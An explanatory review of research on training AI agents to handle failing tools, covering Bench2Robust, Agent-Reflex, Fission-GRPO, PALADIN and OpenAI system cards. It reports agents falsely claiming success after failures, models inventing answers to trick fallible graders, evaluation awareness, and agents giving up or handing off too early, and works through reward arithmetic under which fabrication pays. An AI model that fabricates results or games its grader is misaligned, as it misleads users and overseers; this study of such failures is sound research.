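Random faults are a poor way to teach an agent when to retry, switch tools or ask for help. An agent that blindly repeats every call looks robust if a timeout happens to clear on the next call, while a sensible retry goes unrewarded if the timeout happens to persist. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets in advance which response can succeed. In some episodes, the original tool works if the agent tries again. In others, that tool stays blocked throughout, but the agent can get the same information another way. In the rest, every route is blocked, and the agent should hand the task to a person.

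In the revenue task, the database might time out once in one of these episodes, stay down in another while a reporting tool still lists the orders, and fail along with the reporting tool in a third.

On top of these blocks, the researchers add random faults to 40 percent of calls, with at most five per episode and at most two in a row for the same tool. Six types of fault are loud, such as timeouts and rejected passwords. In the other three, which are silent, the tool leaves important fields empty, returns an outdated status, or changes a number by 10 to 25 percent.

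Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly simulated customer service. With a tool fault rate of 40 percent, scores fell in 69 of the 70 comparisons, by between 1.8 and 46.7 percentage points. The exception, a 6-point rise on a set of only 50 tasks, could be due to chance, as could some of the smaller drops. That fault rate is far higher than most users would tolerate, but lower rates also lowered scores. A 4-billion-parameter model solved about 64 percent of retail tasks with working tools and 53 percent when 5 percent of calls had random faults.

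This model often gave up too early. In one episode, its first customer lookup returned garbled text, and it immediately transferred the customer to a human instead of trying the lookup by email address.

### Training compared with a written note

Chen and colleagues trained this model with a variant of GRPO. The reward for a completed task is

R = max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × turns beyond the twelfth) × repetition factor,

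and the reward for an unfinished one is

R = 0.3 × (share of required actions completed) × repetition factor.

The repetition factor is normally 1, but it falls to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it does so four times. An agent that finishes in 17 turns without repeating itself earns a reward of 0.90, and one that completes two of three required actions earns 0.20. Without this partial credit, all attempts at the same task would have earned the same reward in 38 percent of the training tasks, so the agent would have learned nothing from those tasks.

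The repetition factor somewhat discourages agents from retrying when retrying is justified. A tool can fail at random only twice in a row, so a third identical call is certain to work if the original route is open, but it also halves the reward. The agent still earns more by making that call than by giving up, which yields less than 0.3.

The researchers also wrote a note for the agent's prompt, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory. It lists how often episodes recovered from each type of error with each tool, names alternative tools, and gives rules such as retrying at least once before trying anything else. The agent had this note during training because it rarely recovered from faults without help, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen behavior that almost never occurs. They then tested the trained and untrained models with and without the note on 402 new retail tasks:

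| Model | Working tools | Faulty tools | Faulty tools, with extra alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no note | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with note | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, no note | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with note | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the standard tools, the note alone added 16.8 points and training alone added 6.3, so writing down what engineers know about a tool may help more than training an agent to discover it. The comparison slightly favors the note, because the researchers updated its recovery rates during the test using the graded outcomes of earlier tasks, which a deployed agent might not have. But most of the benefit doesn't depend on the updates. In a separate test on all 1,339 retail tasks, the untrained model scored 23.2 percent without the note, 37.8 percent with a fixed note and 41.6 percent with an updated one.

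Training seems to matter more for some faults that the agent can't easily see. In tasks with timeouts, the note raised success from 12.4 to 32.5 percent, and training raised it to 38.1. In tasks where the tool returned wrong numbers, the note lowered success from 33.8 to 29.2 percent, while the trained model with the note reached 39.8. These figures come from a single training run, so the differences between fault types could partly be chance.

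### Where the faults come from

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, modeled the faults they inserted on real tool errors. They ran agents on nine public benchmarks and collected 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 were errors. Unavailable servers caused about a third of the errors, followed by permission problems and timeouts. The researchers sorted the errors into eight types and inserted them into 20 percent of tool results in their own simulated services. They kept only tasks in which an agent could recover from the errors.

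Real error messages can still have unrealistic causes when they are injected at random. An "invalid argument" message usually means that the agent wrote a bad call, but random injection can produce the same message after a good one. The agent might then learn to rewrite calls that were already correct.

The researchers began training with failed episodes. They restored the service to the moment before the agent's first mistake, gave the model a short written tip about that kind of failure, and let it continue. If the new ending solved the task, they trained the model to reproduce it without the tip. They then used reinforcement learning, with two of every eight attempts in a faulty environment. They also trained the model to favor words that were more likely for a copy of itself given the tips.

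On AgentNoiseBench, which has both faulty tools and confusing users, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 12.3 to 29.1 after training. Much of the gain reflects greater skill at the tasks themselves. On the customer-service half of the benchmark, its score rose from 14.1 to 38.4 with faulty tools and from 26.2 to 62.1 with working ones. The model also became more robust, but by less than the overall gain might imply. It kept 62 percent of its normal score when tools failed, up from 54 percent before training.

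*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own mistakes rather than deliberately broken tools. When the agent makes a bad call, a second model with access to the correct call writes a plausible error message that doesn't reveal it. The agent then makes several new attempts from that point, and training compares these attempts only with one another.

This avoids a problem with ordinary GRPO, which can penalize a good retry for the mistake before it. Suppose the revenue agent misspells a column name and gets an error message identifying the mistake. If half the new attempts correct the spelling and half repeat it, the corrections get positive credit, even if every original attempt at the task failed. The ordinary update still penalizes the misspelling.

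On multi-turn function calls, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.75 percent with this method and 42.75 percent with ordinary GRPO. Its error recovery rate rose by 5.7 points. With a fixed, generic error message, the model scored 44.00 percent, so specific messages seem to account for much of the benefit. In *ReGRPO*, Zhang and Shou (2026) also create failures by altering correct calls, for example by shifting the image area that a text-reading tool examines. Another model then writes a diagnosis of the error, the evidence for it and a plan to fix it.

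*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents by imitation instead of reward. The researchers inserted failures into existing records of tool use, had GPT-5 write the recoveries, and trained models on more than 50,000 of the resulting examples. When a tool fails after training, the agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the response recommended for it.

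With a 12-billion-parameter model, the agent recovered from 89.7 percent of failures, compared with 32.8 percent for a version trained on ordinary tool use. Without looking up stored advice, it recovered from 61.4 percent, so the advice accounted for about half the gain. The agent falsely claimed success after 17 percent of failures, compared with 71 percent for the original model. But GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the agents may partly have learned to produce recoveries that GPT-5 rates highly.

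| Method | Source of the faults | Training signal | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Robust | Simulated errors and blocked tools | Task completion, with partial credit | 20.1% to 26.4% of tasks solved, or 40.8% with the note |
| Agent-Reflex | Error types from real tool logs | Imitation of successful recoveries, then reward and word-by-word feedback | 12.3 to 29.1 on AgentNoiseBench |
| Fission-GRPO | The agent's own bad calls | Reward for new attempts that start after the error | 42.75% to 46.75%, compared with ordinary GRPO |
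| PALADIN | Failures inserted into existing records | Imitation of recoveries written by GPT-5 | 32.8% to 61.4% of failures recovered, or 89.7% with the lookup |

The tests differ too much for these results to rank the methods. All the methods except Bench2Robust focus training on failures that the agent can repair.

### When no tool works

Bench2Robust includes impossible episodes in training but gives no reward for stopping. Chen and colleagues worried that such a reward would encourage the agent to give up too soon, and their test benchmarks don't give credit for stopping either. In an impossible episode, an agent that admits failure can therefore earn the same partial credit as one that falsely claims success. The only guidance toward stopping is a rule in the note that lets the agent transfer the customer after trying everything else.

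The training calculation may even discourage stopping. Each group has eight attempts with working tools and eight with faults, and all 16 share one average. Suppose the attempts with working tools all succeed and earn 1, while the faulty ones are completely blocked and earn 0. The advantages are then +1 and −1, so the blocked attempts get −1 even if the agent was right to stop. Comparing blocked attempts only with one another would avoid this, and Sakib did so by giving every attempt in a group the same faults. The trainer would still need to reward honesty to distinguish it from a false claim.

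After impossible episodes were added to training, the model transferred customers in 33.3 percent of episodes, up from 23.7 percent. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as evidence that the model had learned when to stop, because the figure also includes unnecessary transfers.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's earlier models sometimes invented information when a browsing tool was unreliable. OpenAI suggests that training can teach deception, because a model can earn a high reward by tricking a fallible grader. When training GPT-5, the company disabled tools or made them return error codes, set coding tasks with obstacles that the model couldn't remove, and deleted essential material from users' requests. It then rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task.

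The share of deceptive answers was much lower than for o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the tests closely resemble the training. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding honesty.

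Since GPT-5, OpenAI has published broader measures of deception. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took anonymized ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and estimated how often various deceptive behaviors occurred. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some rates were higher than GPT-5.4's and others were lower. The rate of invented facts appeared to rise, although OpenAI suspects that its method of removing personal details created some false positives.

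OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. None of these measures is directly comparable to GPT-5's 11 percent, because they cover a wide range of ordinary work in which most tools presumably function. A model could do well on them and still invent answers when a tool breaks.

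### How much should an honest report earn?

OpenAI doesn't give the size of its reward for admitting failure, but simple arithmetic shows why the size matters. Suppose the agent has time for only one more action. An accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one earns 0, and an honest report of failure earns h. The grader accepts a made-up answer 20 percent of the time, and another real attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time if the task is still possible.

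When nothing works, the agent will report this honestly only if h, the reward for doing so, is more than 0.2. When the task is still possible, it will keep trying only if h is less than 0.6. A reward of 0.4 satisfies both conditions. At 0.1, the agent gets more reward on average by inventing an answer, and at 0.7 it gives up on tasks it could have finished 60 percent of the time.

The upper limit is less strict if the agent can still report honestly after another attempt fails. Let s be the chance that the next attempt succeeds and c the penalty for making it. Another attempt is worthwhile if

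s + (1 − s)h − c > h, or s(1 − h) > c.

The agent usually doesn't know whether a fault is permanent, so s falls with each failed retry. Say 80 percent of outages are temporary, and a retry during a temporary outage works half the time. The first retry then has a 40 percent chance of success. After five failed retries, there is only an 11 percent chance that the outage is temporary, and a sixth retry has about a 6 percent chance. If each retry carries a penalty of 0.05, and a made-up answer still passes 20 percent of the time, the best policy is:

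| Reward for an honest report | Retries before the agent gives up | What it does then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | Invents an answer |
| 0.4 | 5 | Reports the failure |
| 0.9 | 0 | Reports the failure |

With a reward of 0.9, the agent gives up immediately, even though five retries would have solved the problem in 77.5 percent of cases. Chen and colleagues were right to worry about premature stopping, but a moderate reward wouldn't have caused it in this example.

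A trainer who broke the tool herself can do better by rewarding an honest report only when she has blocked every route. Even with a reward of 0.9, reporting immediately would then earn only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 on average, because only 20 percent of outages are permanent. Retrying once and then reporting would earn 0.53 after the penalty. After five failed retries, the outage is almost certainly permanent, and an honest report would earn about 0.80. The drawback is that an agent that honestly reports failure on a solvable task gets no reward.

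She can also reduce the reward for fabrication. In a blocked episode, the agent couldn't have obtained the answer from its tools, so she can reject any answer the agent attributes to them. Or she can subtract 0.25 for every invented answer that the grader catches. If it catches 80 percent, inventing an answer earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 on average, and even a small reward for honesty makes honesty the better choice. But the grader has to distinguish invention from an honest mistake. If it treats a total from 400 tidy rows as a fabrication, the agent loses reward for trusting a tool that showed no sign of a fault.

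### Faults that training didn't include

An agent that learns to retry after a particular error message may not know how to handle an unfamiliar fault. Some evidence that these skills carry over is encouraging, but there is little of it. Bench2Robust used the same nine fault types in training and testing. When Chen and colleagues moved the trained retail agent to other tasks without a note, its success rate was higher than the untrained model's by 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks and 1.5 points (three tasks out of 200) on general function-calling tasks.

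Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN kept 95.2 percent of its recovery performance on unfamiliar tools. This result is hard to interpret because the recovery rates they list for unseen errors match those from their main test for all four models.

Agent-Reflex trains an agent on eight types of fault, all of which come with an error message. Yet among the tool faults in AgentNoiseBench, the agent improved most on misleading results, which contain no such message. Misleading and incomplete results were also the only tool faults on which it clearly beat both the untrained model and a strong rival. Dong and colleagues designed the training faults without reference to this benchmark, so the agent had not been trained specifically for it.

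The written tips may explain this better than the broken tools do. One tip, for a financial data service, is to compare the returned rows with the requested range and count, and it comes with a warning about agents that report incomplete results as complete. This is nearly the row-count check that the revenue agent needs. Dong and colleagues removed several parts of the training one at a time, and each removal lowered the score. But none of these tests separates the effect of practice with loud faults from the effect of advice about silent ones.

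Honesty may transfer less easily than recovery. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that have no proper answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. The model recognized 53 percent of the cases in which it should have declined to answer, compared with 44 percent for o3, a much smaller improvement than on broken browsing tools. The model has an obvious reason to admit failure when a tool is disabled, but it has to notice a false premise first, and probably a silently truncated table too.

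Simulated faults can also teach habits that are unsafe in real use. In Bench2Robust, a call that returns a loud error never takes effect, so the agent can always repeat it safely. With a real tool, a call that returns an error may still have taken effect, so an immediate retry could repeat an order or a payment. Training would need some episodes in which the call succeeded despite the error, so that checking whether it took effect before retrying earns more reward than retrying right away.

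A model may recognize a deliberately broken tool as a test. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as one reason its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra may not reflect how the model behaves elsewhere. If every outage in training has the same wording and confessing is always rewarded, the agent could learn to confess in response to that wording. A stricter test would use types of fault that never appeared in training, mix them into ordinary tasks at realistic rates, and record how often the agent finishes the task and how often it invents a result.
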